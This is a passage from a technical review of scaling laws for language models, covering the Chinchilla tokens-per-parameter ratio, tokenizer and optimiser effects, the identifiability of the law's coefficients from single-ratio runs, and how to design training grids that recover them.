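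In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of the 50 models listed in the Chinchilla study from their published widths and depths. The standard formula gave a different size from the one reported for every model, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Counting five attention matrices per layer instead of the usual four reproduced 44 of the 50 reported sizes.

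They then refitted the law with each set of sizes, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. For every tenfold increase in compute, it fell by 1.2 tokens per parameter with the reported sizes and by 0.6 with the standard formula, a difference well within the uncertainty.

To find out how large an error would matter, Schaeffer and colleagues distorted the model sizes. When they multiplied every size by the same constant c, the fit multiplied the scale coefficient A by c^α and left the exponents almost unchanged. If the exponents are equal, this divides the best ratio of tokens to parameters by c. Counting every model as twice its true size would turn a best ratio of 20 into 10 at every compute budget.

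Adding the same number to every model's parameter count had a different effect. An extra 40 million nearly doubles the count for the smallest Chinchilla model but barely changes it for one with 16 billion parameters, which bends the relation between loss and model size and so changes the fitted exponent. As the added number went from about −40 million to +40 million, the fitted α rose from 0.20 to 0.48, while β showed no trend. With β at 0.366, an α of 0.20 would halve the best ratio of tokens to parameters for each tenfold increase in compute, and an α of 0.48 would raise it by 37%. Leaving out the embeddings is an error of this kind that makes the counts too low, and it produces the falling ratio that Kaplan and colleagues reported.

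Stretching or compressing the whole range of sizes also changed the slope of the trend. Random errors mostly made the estimates less certain, though large ones also raised the ratio.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla's advice. Their tests support this with respect to the parameter counts. But the tests all use the losses from the original runs, so they cannot show whether a developer with another tokenizer, optimiser or dataset would also find 20 tokens per parameter.

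### What changes the level of the ratio

Released models are a poor guide to the compute-optimal ratio. Meta, for example, deliberately overtrained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. Finding the optimal ratio requires experiments that vary model size at a fixed compute budget.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters is very sensitive to the scale coefficients, so making each token more useful, or each parameter less useful, could lower it considerably.

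The most obvious candidate is the tokenizer, since a token is an arbitrary unit. A tokenizer with longer tokens splits the same text into fewer of them. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with an architecture that reads raw bytes and groups them into tokens inside the network, so they could set the average token length freely. They trained 988 such models, with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, at average token lengths from 1 to 12 bytes. The common method of splitting text into word fragments gives about 4.6 bytes per token in English.

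A given text takes less compute to process when its tokens are longer. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of compute, the best number of bytes grew as the token length to the power 0.48, and the best number of parameters as the token length to the power 0.52. The freed compute should therefore go about equally to more text and a larger model, which keeps the ratio of bytes to parameters nearly constant. This conflicts with a universal rule of 20 tokens per parameter, under which doubling the token length would double the text needed for a model of a given size.

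Limisiewicz and colleagues found that at 10²⁰ operations, the best ratio was about 60 bytes per parameter for every token length, counting only the main network's parameters and not embeddings. That is 60 tokens per parameter if each token is one byte, 13 with ordinary word fragments and 5 with tokens of 12 bytes. They found the same pattern in languages other than English and with conventional tokenizers, for which they trained another 320 models. They advise developers who change tokenizers to keep the ratio of bytes to parameters the same and let the ratio of tokens to parameters change.

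The best ratio can be well below 20 even with a conventional tokenizer. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary transformers with looped ones, which pass each token through the same group of layers more than once. They used the GPT-2 tokenizer, the filtered web corpus FineWeb and the recent optimiser Muon. At each of five compute budgets, they trained models of five sizes and located the minimum loss.

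| Architecture | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 5.3 |
| Ordinary transformer, deeper | 5.7 |
| One pass, with the looped model's extra normalisation step | 5.8 |
| Two passes, separate weights for each | 6.1 |
| Two passes, shared weights | 6.4 |

For models that start with two passes and switch to four partway through training, the best ratios were 7 to 8 tokens per initial parameter. The architecture therefore had some effect on the best ratio, but all these ratios were much closer to each other than to 20.

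Part of that gap may come from how parameters are counted. In models this small, the vocabulary tables are a large share of the parameters, and the table for incoming tokens takes almost no compute. Leaving it out raises the best ratio for the model with separate weights from 6.1 to 7.4, which is still far below 20. The Muon optimiser is a plausible reason for much of the rest, since a model that learns more from each token needs fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and their data and model design also differ from Chinchilla's.

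A small error in the ratio made little difference to compute in their experiments, as the flat minimum would suggest. For the growing model with separate weights, training on 6 tokens per parameter instead of 8 changed the compute needed for a given loss by less than 5%. Using 20 when the optimum is 5, a fourfold error, would take about 18% more compute.

### What makes the ratio rise or fall with compute

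The trend depends only on the exponents, and any fault that affects small runs more than large ones looks like a difference between the exponents. The long warm-up, the oversized batches and the missing last layer all affected small runs more.

The training data may also affect the trend. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the parabola method on two other datasets, with four budgets each, and obtained an exponent for model size of 0.50 on C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 on computer code from GitHub. In *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported larger differences, with exponents of 0.450 on an early version of its own dataset, 0.524 on a later version and 0.578 on OpenWebText2. With each tenfold increase in compute, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would rise by 26% on the early data and fall by 30% on OpenWebText2. DeepSeek attributed the differences to data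 quality, arguing that better data justifies putting more of any new compute into model size.

That explanation can't be complete, because Porian and colleagues also got an exponent of 0.518 on OpenWebText2, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.54. Two teams thus got different exponents from the same text, using different training recipes and measures of model size. DeepSeek measured size by the operations a model performs per token, including attention. If we take a sixth of that number as the parameter count, DeepSeek's main formula gives about 22 tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ training operations and 14 at 10²⁴.

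The trend can be much steeper outside ordinary text, as in the chemical language models of the previous section. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) also found a falling ratio in *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models*. They trained 300 models of up to 650 million parameters on molecules written as strings of characters in five notations. In all five fits β was far larger than α, so under the Chinchilla law the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows.

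How much the ratio falls is uncertain. Xu and colleagues report slopes that do not match between tables, and for one notation, SAFE, they report a rising ratio, which is inconsistent with their own exponents. The fitted values of α are tiny, between 0.02 and 0.06. At 0.02, making the model ten times larger shrinks the model term by only about 4%, so over the range they tested this term is hard to distinguish from the irreducible loss.

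For English text, recent studies find little change in the ratio as compute grows, but they do not establish that it is constant. In Limisiewicz and colleagues' formula, the best number of bytes per parameter falls by 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, or by about a quarter over the whole range of their budgets. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant drift for any of the five architectures in the table. But they tested only five budgets per architecture, spanning a factor of about five, so they could easily have missed a moderate drift.

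Small departures from an exponent of 0.5 matter when a developer extrapolates. If compute grows 100,000-fold, the best ratio of tokens to parameters halves if the exponent for model size is 0.53 and doubles if it is 0.47, though both exponents round to 0.5. Meta's Llama 3 team found that the best number of tokens grew with an exponent of 0.53, which corresponds to 0.47 for model size. From pilot runs of up to 10²² operations, they projected that the best allocation of their full budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. By the same trend, the best ratio at the largest pilot budget was in the twenties.

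Meta's ratio of 41 tokens per parameter is compatible with a ratio near 20 at the scale of the experiments, and much of the increase comes from extrapolating the trend to 3,800 times as much compute. The figure also depends on how Meta located the minimum at each pilot budget. If the token count was too high by the 60% that Czech and colleagues estimated, the ratio would fall from 41 to about 16.

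## Why can runs at one ratio not separate the effect of model size from that of data?

Most of the estimates in the previous section came from experiments that varied model size at a fixed compute budget, so the runs covered many ratios of tokens to parameters. Suppose a research team instead trains every model, from the smallest to the largest, on k tokens per parameter. On a chart with N on one axis and D on the other, these runs lie on a ray, the straight line D = kN through the origin. Along it the Chinchilla law becomes

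L(N, kN) = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

When the ratio is fixed, the model-size and data terms in the loss are both powers of the parameter count N. The runs give a single curve of loss against N, and from it the team has to work out how much of the loss comes from limited model size and how much from limited data.

### Equal exponents

If α = β, the two terms merge:

L = E + ψ/N^α, where ψ = A + B/k^α

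Kricheli and colleagues call this the reduced model. Runs on the ray can determine ψ, but every pair of A and B that gives the same ψ fits the runs equally well.

For example, suppose both exponents are 0.35, k is 20, and the fit gives ψ = 1,200. Since 20^0.35 is 2.853, B must equal 2.853 × (1,200 − A), and A can be anything from 0 to 1,200. The table compares three choices of A. The best ratio is (B/A)^(1/α), and the last three columns give the predicted reducible loss of a model with 1 billion parameters.

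| A | B | Best tokens per parameter | Reducible loss at 2 tokens per parameter | At 20 | At 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2,568 | 462 | 1.639 | 0.850 | 0.497 |
| 600 | 1,712 | 20 | 1.376 | 0.850 | 0.615 |
| 900 | 856 | 0.87 | 1.113 | 0.850 | 0.732 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the three pairs predict the same loss for every model size, but at other ratios their predictions differ. Going from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by 0.353 with the first pair and by only 0.118 with the third. If the best ratio were really 20, a developer who trained at the best ratio implied by either of the other pairs would need 2.3 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

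Under the three pairs, limited model size also accounts for 25%, 50% and 75% of the reducible loss on the ray. More precise measurements on the ray would not show which share is correct, because the three pairs give identical predictions there. Kricheli and colleagues warn against attributing loss in this way unless the training runs span a two-dimensional region of N and D.

### Unequal exponents

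Fitted exponents are rarely exactly equal. Hoffmann and colleagues published 0.34 and 0.28, and with a gap like that the law on a ray is

L = E + N^(−α) × [A + (B/k^β) N^(α−β)]

The factor N^(α−β) now changes with model size, so moving weight from B to A changes the shape of the curve, but only slightly. If α−β is 0.06, the factor grows by 32% when the model becomes a hundred times larger. If it is 0.018, as in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the factor grows by 9%.

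When reducible loss is plotted against model size on logarithmic axes, a single power law gives a straight line, while a sum of two with different exponents gives a curve. The curve's steepness at each size is the average of α and β, weighted by the values of the two terms. With A = 406, B = 411 and 20 tokens per parameter, the steepness is 0.306 at 100 million parameters and 0.302 at 10 billion. This slight bend is the only evidence in runs at one ratio for separating the two terms, and overestimating the irreducible loss E by 0.008 would cancel most of it.

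Very different constants can therefore give nearly the same curve. If we halve B in the same law, raise A from 406 to 652 and raise E by 0.049, no predicted loss on the ray changes by more than 0.007 between 100 million and 10 billion parameters. But the best ratio at 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations falls from 41 tokens per parameter to about 1, and the predicted loss of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 200 tokens per parameter rises by 0.12.

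Even perfect measurements could not show which exponent belongs to model size and which to data, because the curve is a sum of two powers of N. The constants α = 0.34, A = 406, β = 0.28, B = 411 give the same losses at this ratio as α = 0.28, A = 178, β = 0.34, B = 1,124. Under the first set, the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises by 25% for each tenfold increase in compute, while under the second it falls by 20%. At 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, the best ratio is 41 tokens per parameter under the first set and 10 under the second. A researcher would need other evidence about which exponent is larger to choose between them.

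A similar problem arises in signal processing. On a ray, the law is a constant plus two decaying exponentials in ln N, and if each model is larger than the last by the same factor, the runs sample this curve at equal intervals. Recovering the rates and heights of exponentials from equally spaced samples means solving a set of equations called a Prony system. *Geometry of error amplification in solving Prony system with near-colliding nodes* (Akinshin, Goldman and Yomdin, 2017) shows that when the rates almost coincide, measurement errors are magnified in the solution along particular curves and surfaces in the space of possible answers. On a ray, the main error of this kind is the one in the example, where A goes up, B goes down and E shifts to compensate.

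### The Jacobian and the condition number

The Jacobian, J, is a table that measures how much each constant matters to each run. It has one row for each training run and one column for each constant, and each entry is the change in that run's predicted loss per unit change in that constant. On a ray, the entries for a model with N parameters are:

| Constant | Entry in the Jacobian |
|---|---|
| A | N^(−α) |
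| B | k^(−β) N^(−β) |
| E | 1 |
| α | −A N^(−α) ln N |
| β | −B k^(−β) N^(−β) ln(kN) |

If the constants change by small amounts δ, the predicted losses change by Jδ, and the squares of those changes sum to δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ. Each eigenvalue of JᵀJ, the normal matrix, measures how quickly the fit worsens as the constants move in the corresponding direction. If an eigenvalue is large, even a small move worsens the fit noticeably, so the data determine that combination of constants well. The constants can move a long way with little effect on the fit in any direction whose eigenvalue is close to zero.

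The condition number of JᵀJ is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. When the measurement errors are independent and have the same variance σ², the covariance matrix of the estimates is approximately σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹. The ratio of the standard error in the worst direction to that in the best is therefore the square root of the condition number, so a condition number of 10,000 gives a ratio of 100.

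Kricheli and colleagues show how the condition number for A and B depends on the gap between the exponents. A run's entry in the A column is f = N^(−α), and its entry in the B column is k^(−β)fh, where h = N^(α−β). If h were the same for every run, the columns would be proportional, and a rise in A could exactly cancel a fall in B.

For A and B alone, the normal matrix has two rows and two columns. Its determinant, which is the product of its two eigenvalues, is

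k^(−2β) × [Σf² × Σf²h² − (Σf²h)²] = k^(−2β) × (Σf²)² × Var(h)

where each sum runs over the training runs and Var(h) is the variance of h, with each run weighted by f². When the gap is small, h is approximately 1 + (α−β) ln N, so

Var(h) ≈ (α−β)² × Var(ln N)

The determinant therefore shrinks as the square of the gap α−β. The sum of the eigenvalues does not shrink, so the larger one stays roughly constant and the smaller one is proportional to (α−β)². The condition number then grows as 1/(α−β)², so halving a small gap roughly quadruples it.

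The next table gives the results for three runs, with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. α is 0.34 throughout. The last column compares the standard error of A when B is unknown with its standard error when B is known.

| Exponent gap | Condition number for A and B | Increase in the standard error of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 800 | 14 times |
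| 0.03 | 3,500 | 28 times |
| 0.018 | 12,900 | 47 times |

For α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, Kricheli and colleagues obtain a condition number between 1,000 and 10,000, using 14 model sizes from 5 to 77 million parameters and ratios from 1 to 20. The inverse square of the gap between α and β, 1/0.06² ≈ 278, describes only how fast the condition number grows as the gap shrinks. The exact value also depends on the units, so counting tokens in billions would change it without making A or B easier to estimate. The correlation between the estimates of A and B does not depend on the units, and it is −0.997 in the three-run example with a gap of 0.06.

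### When all five constants are unknown

The calculation so far has treated E and the exponents as known, which understates the difficulty. The true value of A is 406. If each of the three losses has a typical error of 0.01 and the gap is 0.06, the standard error of A is about 5 when A is the only unknown, 63 when B is also unknown, and 271 when E is unknown too. Three runs cannot determine the exponents as well, because five unknowns need at least five runs.

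Estimating the exponents as well adds a second weak direction. If α = β, every entry in the β column is a fixed combination of the entries in the α and A columns, so only three of the five columns are independent. When the exponents are close but unequal, two combinations of constants are therefore poorly determined. For a ray at 20 tokens per parameter, Kricheli and colleagues found numerically that the condition number for all five constants grows as the inverse sixth power of the gap between the exponents. At the published exponents it is about 10¹⁴, even after they scale the columns to equal length. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so a program that works directly with the normal matrix would have few reliable digits left.

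They also compare the confidence interval for A in the full law with the one for ψ in the reduced model. They prove that the ratio of the two widths grows at least as fast as the inverse of the gap. At a gap of 0.06, the proof guarantees a ratio of only 0.16, while direct calculation gives about 10,000. The calculated ratio is so large partly because the reduced model assumes equal exponents, which leaves it with only three unknowns.

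A wide interval for A can also have a cause that does not depend on the ray. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) fitted the Chinchilla law separately for five optimisers, using models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters at four ratios between 30 and 200. They repeated each fit with one run left out at a time. For AdamW, the most common optimiser, A was 4,966 ± 4,612, while α was 0.49 ± 0.03. The two estimates moved together, keeping A/N^α nearly constant, and B and β moved together in the same way. At 300 million parameters, for example, if α rises by 0.03, A must be 1.8 times larger to leave A/N^α unchanged.

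This trade-off is less harmful because each term stays roughly the same size at the model sizes in the study. On a single ray, the sizes of the terms are uncertain even for models the team has trained. In the three-pairs example, A/N^α could account for anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of those models' reducible loss.

### Formal and practical identifiability

Other fields that fit models with many constants distinguish between what perfect data could determine and what real data can. *The geometry of sloppiness* (2016) calls a constant structurally identifiable if perfect data could determine it. A and B are not structurally identifiable when the exponents are equal, however many models are trained at the one ratio. They are when the exponents differ, except that the two terms may be interchangeable. Kricheli and colleagues prove that five different model sizes are enough in the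 unequal case to make all five columns of the Jacobian independent.

A constant is practically identifiable only if the uncertainty in its estimate is acceptably small. *Think before you fit* (2025), a paper on models in systems biology, points out that data can determine a combination of constants well while leaving the individual constants uncertain. ψ is such a combination when all runs use the same ratio of tokens to parameters and the exponents are nearly equal.

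Researchers often call a model "sloppy" when its condition number is very large. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, caution that this does not prove that the constants are unidentifiable. The condition number only compares the best-determined direction with the worst-determined one, and even the worst may be determined well enough if the measurements are very precise. In the three-run example, reducing the error in each loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 would cut the standard error of A from 271 to 2.7. However, training losses typically vary by more than 0.0001 between runs that differ only in their random seed.

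A Jacobian calculation can also mislead because it applies only near one set of constants. *On structural and practical identifiability* (2021) recommends profile likelihood instead. For a scaling law, this means fixing A at a series of values, refitting the other constants each time and recording how much the fit worsens. If the fit hardly worsens over a wide range of A, the data do not determine A. In the three-pairs example, with both exponents fixed at 0.35, the fit would be equally good at every value of A from 0 to 1,200.

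### Why a new loss function or more sizes help so little

Changing the measure of error cannot separate laws that make the same predictions. If α = β, the three pairs in the first table get the same score from least squares, a Huber function or any other comparison of predicted and measured losses.

The argument extends to exponents that are nearly equal. Changing the measure of error reweights the runs, which multiplies each row of the Jacobian by some number. The entries for A and B in a row are multiplied by the same number, so two nearly proportional columns stay nearly proportional. Kricheli and colleagues prove that the condition number still grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents for any smooth measure whose weights stay between two fixed positive numbers. This covers weighted least squares and fits to the logarithm of the loss. It also covers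 the Huber function when the errors are small enough to fall in its quadratic range.

A better search method has the same limitation. Czech and colleagues recommend searching only over α and β and solving directly for E, A and B at each step, which removes the ill-conditioned directions from the search. This method finds the best fit more reliably, but it doesn't show whether a very different fit is almost as good.

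Repeating every run four times halves all the standard errors but leaves the condition number unchanged. Adding larger models at the same ratio widens the range of ln N, but these models get little weight because the weight, f² = N^(−2α), falls as N grows. In the three-run example, the model with 100 million parameters has 80% of the weight and the one with 10 billion has 3%.

Training a fourth model with 100 billion parameters, also on 20 tokens per parameter, would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about twice as many as Chinchilla took. If E and the exponents are known, adding this run lowers the standard error of A by only 11%. If E is unknown, the run helps more because the larger model's loss is closer to E, and the standard error of A falls from 271 to 154.

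Suppose the team instead trains a second model with 100 million parameters, this time on 200 tokens per parameter. This run needs 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred-thousandth as many, and it lowers the standard error of A from 271 to 12. The new model is trained on 20 billion tokens, the same number as the existing model with 1 billion parameters. The data term in the law is therefore the same for both, so the difference between their losses comes entirely from model size.

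### What one ray does identify

Runs at one ratio can still determine the reduced model, which has three constants (ψ, an exponent and E). Kricheli and colleagues show that three different model sizes are enough to identify them, however close α and β are. If α and β differ, the fitted exponent falls between the two. In the example with exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, it would be about 0.30.

These three constants can be uncertain too. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, generated artificial data from a law of the same form, E + A/x^α, and mapped every set of constants that fitted the data nearly as well as the best set. These sets formed a long, curved region in which the constants varied together, and their predictions diverged as x grew. The map used a generous definition of a near-best fit, but in another artificial example, even fits within 1% of the best gave widely different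 forecasts. E is particularly hard to estimate because, as Videau and colleagues note, the other constants can easily shift to offset a change in it.

More runs over a wider range of sizes do reduce this uncertainty, because the reduced model has no pair of terms to separate. Kricheli and colleagues advise studies with a single ratio to report the reduced model and leave out A and B.

### Assuming that the ray is optimal

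A team that wants A and B anyway can add an assumption. If the models on the ray are compute-optimal, they satisfy the balance condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

With equal exponents and D = kN, this simplifies to A = B/k^α. The two parts of ψ are then equal, so A = ψ/2 and B = ψk^α/2. If ψ = 1,200 and k = 20, then A = 600 and B = 1,712, as in the middle row of the first table.

Using these coefficients to estimate the best ratio is circular. The formula (B/A)^(1/α) becomes (k^α)^(1/α), which is k, the ratio used in training. If the true coefficients were 300 and 2,568, the best ratio would be 462, but the calculation would still return 20. If the team had trained all its models on 100 tokens per parameter and made the same assumption, it would have concluded that 100 was best.

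The assumption is more useful when the evidence for the best ratio comes from other experiments on the same kind of model and data. The assumed ratio doesn't need to be very accurate, because the best ratio is so sensitive to A and B that a large error in it causes only a small error in the coefficients. For example, if the team assumes that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal and the true figure is 40, their estimate of 600 for A is only 14% above the correct value of 528.

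If the exponents are unequal, a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters satisfies the balance condition at only one model size, so it is optimal at only one compute budget. A developer could instead vary the ratio with scale to train every model at its own optimum, in which case D would grow as N^(α/β). With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the ratio would rise 2.7-fold between 100 million and 10 billion parameters.

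This would make A and B harder to separate. At the optimum the data term is always α/β times the model term, so the law reduces to

L = E + (1 + α/β)A/N^α

Kricheli and colleagues show that along a perfectly compute-optimal path, the columns for A and B are exactly proportional, whatever the gap between the exponents. Although each model on this path has a different ratio, together they provide even less information about A and B than models trained at one fixed ratio. For this reason, their test of whether the planned ratios are spread widely enough assumes that the team trains the same model sizes at every ratio.

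## Which runs should be trained to make the coefficients recoverable?

Runs at several ratios of tokens to parameters can separate the model term from the data term if the ratios are far enough apart. The necessary spread depends mainly on β, so a team can work it out before training anything. The compute required is the harder problem, because a run at a high ratio needs many more tokens.

### How far apart the ratios have to be

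Take a run's entry in the B column of the Jacobian and divide it by its entry in the A column. The result is

u = k^(−β) × N^(α−β)

To separate A from B, u has to vary between runs. If every run uses the same ratio k, u varies only slightly, through N^(α−β). Using different ratios also varies k^(−β), so A and B can be separated even if α and β are equal.

The condition number κ for A and B follows from how much u varies:

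κ + 2 + 1/κ = (1 + mean of u²)² / (variance of u)

Here each run has a weight of N^(−2α), as in the single-ray calculation. Kricheli and colleagues turn this formula into a test by dropping the factor N^(α−β), so that a team needs to know only its planned ratios and a rough value of β. If the team trains the same model sizes at every ratio, the test puts κ at 100 or less when

variance of k^(−β) ≥ (1 + mean of k^(−2β))² / 100

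The target of 100 is a choice, and it means that the standard error in the worst direction is about ten times that in the best. For two ratios, the variance is the square of half the difference between the two values of k^(−β). The table works through two examples with β = 0.28.

| | 20 and 400 tokens per parameter | 20 and 100 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Values of k^(−0.28) | 0.432 and 0.187 | 0.432 and 0.275 |
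| Variance | 0.0151 | 0.0061 |
| Mean of the squares | 0.111 | 0.131 |
| Threshold | 0.0123 | 0.0128 |
| Variance ÷ threshold | 1.22 (pass) | 0.48 (fail) |
| Implied condition number | 82 | 208 |

With a first ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the second ratio must be at least 13.4 times as high to pass if β is 0.28, and at least 19.7 times as high if β is 0.40. A team unsure of β can use the larger factor, which gives a second ratio of about 400 tokens per parameter.

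If the number of runs stays the same, adding ratios between the two ends makes the result worse, because variance is largest when half the values are at each extreme. A third ratio of 89, the geometric mean of 20 and 400, lowers the first design's margin from 1.22 to 0.84. In their own experiments, Kricheli and colleagues trained models at twelve ratios between 1 and 5, a design that reaches only 0.40 times the threshold. Training only at ratios 1 and 5 would have reached 1.13 times the threshold. However, intermediate ratios can reveal that the law has the wrong shape, so Kricheli and colleagues recommend a third ratio if the budget allows it.

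The test is only a first screen because it drops the factor N^(α−β). When the exponents differ by 0.06, that factor is about 2.6 for a model with 10 million parameters and 3.5 for one with a billion. Kricheli and colleagues calculated the exact condition number for ten of their own model sizes. It was 27 for ratios of 20 and 400, and 80 for ratios of 20 and 100, so the second pair meets the target even though it fails the test. The pair 1 and 5 passes the test but has an exact condition number of 148. Across 432 designs with two ratios, the exact value was between 0.06 and 3.4 times the value implied by the test. There is little reason to skip the exact calculation, since it needs only the planned N and D of each run and rough exponents.

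A lower condition number does not always mean a better design, because the condition number depends on the units. With the same model sizes, ratios of 1 and 20 determine A exactly as well as ratios of 20 and 400, because each pair differs by a factor of 20.

### How published studies fare

Kricheli and colleagues applied the test to published scaling studies. They began with 206 candidate papers, including the 51 in the survey *(Mis)Fitting*. They excluded most because the papers fitted a law in a single variable or no explicit law. Of the 24 designs left, 11 passed and 13 failed. Three of the 13 failed because every run had the same token-to-parameter ratio.

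The next table shows four of the designs. MiniCPM is a family of small language models, the OLMo ladder is a series of small models used to forecast the test scores of larger ones, and DataDecide is a suite of models used to compare training datasets.

| Design | Distinct ratios | Tokens per parameter | Variance ÷ threshold | Implied condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 151 | 0.036 to 341 | 5.55 | 18 |
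| MiniCPM | 6 | 10 to 60 | 0.30 | 330 |
| OLMo ladder | 4 | 20 to 200 | 0.47 | 210 |
| DataDecide | 1 | 100 | 0 | infinite |

A design that doesn't make the coefficients recoverable can still show how loss falls along the ratios it covers. But it gives a poor estimate of how the loss divides between model size and data, so any conclusion that rests on this division is uncertain. MiniCPM's recommendation of 192 training tokens per parameter, over three times the highest ratio in its fit, depends heavily on that division. DataDecide mostly avoided the problem by fitting a law in compute alone, which predicted the results of its 1-billion-parameter models with an average error of 6.5%. A version with separate terms for N and D had an error of 231%.

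A design that misses the target condition number of 100 can still forecast accurately. For example, the OLMo ladder's predictions of a measure of loss on test questions were off by only 5.2% and 6.6% for two larger models, trained on 571 and 385 tokens per parameter. Most of the failing designs also missed narrowly. Of the ten that used more than one ratio, nine have implied condition numbers between 120 and 380. Standard errors scale with the square root of the condition number, so even at 380, the uncertainty in the worst direction relative to the best is only about twice what it is at 100.

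Passing the test doesn't guarantee accurate constants either. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs pass easily, yet their published constants were inaccurate because the fitting program stopped too early. The count of 11 passes and 13 failures also depends on how the test is applied. The test assumes that a study trains the same model sizes at every ratio, but few published studies do, and none of the 11 passing designs does. When Kricheli and colleagues weighted each run by its model size, as the exact formula requires, two of the passes became failures. When they used β = 0.28 for every study instead of each study's own estimate, the count became 14 passes and 10 failures.

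Kricheli and colleagues examined whether a wider spread of ratios also leads to better predictions, using public data from other teams' runs. From each collection they drew pairs of equal-sized subsets, one with a narrow range of ratios and one with a wider range. They fitted a law to each subset and compared the errors at ratios outside both ranges. In five collections of fully trained models, each tenfold increase in the wider subset's advantage on the test raised the narrow subset's relative error by 40%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 52%. But the wider subset had the lower error in only 47% of the pairs. A wider spread helps when the difference is large, but a modest difference is a poor guide to which fit will predict better.

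### What a wide spread costs

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations. At a fixed ratio of k tokens per parameter, this is 6kN², so compute grows with the square of model size. Kricheli and colleagues give an example with ten model sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained at both 20 and 400 tokens per parameter. These 20 runs take 3.9 × 10²¹ operations. The runs at the higher ratio account for 95% of that, and the largest run for 61%.

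Much of this compute is unnecessary. Suppose the team trains all ten sizes at 20 tokens per parameter but only the five smallest at 400. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exact condition number for A and B is 27 for both this reduced design and the full one. If the exponents are known but B and E are not, and each loss has a typical error of 0.01, the standard error of A is 2.9 for the full design and 3.0 for the reduced one. The reduced design takes 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations, about 19 times less compute. However, it measures the benefit of extra data only in small models and relies on the law's assumption that large models benefit equally.

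Runs with equal compute but different model sizes cover a range of token-to-parameter ratios, because a model four times larger gets a quarter of the tokens and so has a ratio 16 times lower. One such set is not enough, because raising A and B together and lowering E gives almost the same curve. For example, five models with 250 million to 4 billion parameters, each trained with 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, cover ratios from 320 down to 1.25. Under the same assumptions, the standard error of A is 60. Adding five runs at the same ratios, each using a tenth of the compute of the original runs, reduces it to 8 and raises total compute by 10%.

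Equal-compute sets also let us see roughly where the minimum loss lies at each budget without assuming how the loss depends on N and D across budgets. But this requires several runs at every budget, including the largest. If each budget is three times the previous one and has the same number of runs, the runs at the largest budget use about two thirds of the total compute.

A full grid, which trains every model size on every token budget, is the most informative layout because it can test whether the effects of model size and data are additive. For example, if a small and a large model each get a short and a long training run, the extra tokens must lower the loss of both models by the same amount under the Chinchilla law. Checking this requires the large model's long run, which uses the most compute of the four. A full grid has many such runs, and they account for most of its compute. The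 part of the Farseer collection that Videau and colleagues used for fitting has 302 runs and took 5.0 × 10²² operations, about a twelfth of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

### The L-shaped grid

Videau and colleagues propose training only the runs along the two edges of the grid that take the least compute. The smallest models train on a wide range of token budgets, which shows how the data term shrinks. Models of many sizes also train on the smallest token budgets, which shows how the model term shrinks. The runs form an L on a chart of N against D.

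They tested this layout on Farseer and on SK-Grid, their own collection of 134 runs with models of 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters. On Farseer, the L-shaped grid used 5.1 × 10²¹ operations, about a tenth of the full grid's compute. On SK-Grid, it used 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about a fifth of the full grid's 3.1 × 10²¹.

They then fitted two laws to each grid, the Chinchilla law and a coupled law with an extra exponent that lets the benefit of data depend on model size. The table gives the average percentage error in predicted loss, first for held-out runs within the grid's range and then for runs beyond it.

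| Collection and grid | Law | Within range | Larger models | More tokens | Far beyond in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, full | Chinchilla | 0.77 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| Farseer, full | Coupled | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.31 |
| Farseer, L-shaped | Chinchilla | 2.51 | 4.32 | 3.29 | 9.82 |
| Farseer, L-shaped | Coupled | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.35 | 1.51 |
| SK-Grid, full | Chinchilla | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
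| SK-Grid, full | Coupled | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| SK-Grid, L-shaped | Chinchilla | 2.19 | 6.09 | 3.63 | 14.63 |
| SK-Grid, L-shaped | Coupled | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1.15 |

With the coupled law, the L-shaped grid is nearly as accurate as the full grid, and more accurate for the most distant Farseer runs. With the Chinchilla law, the L-shaped grid loses too much accuracy. An error of 14.6% on a loss of 2 is about 0.3, which is far too large for planning a training run.

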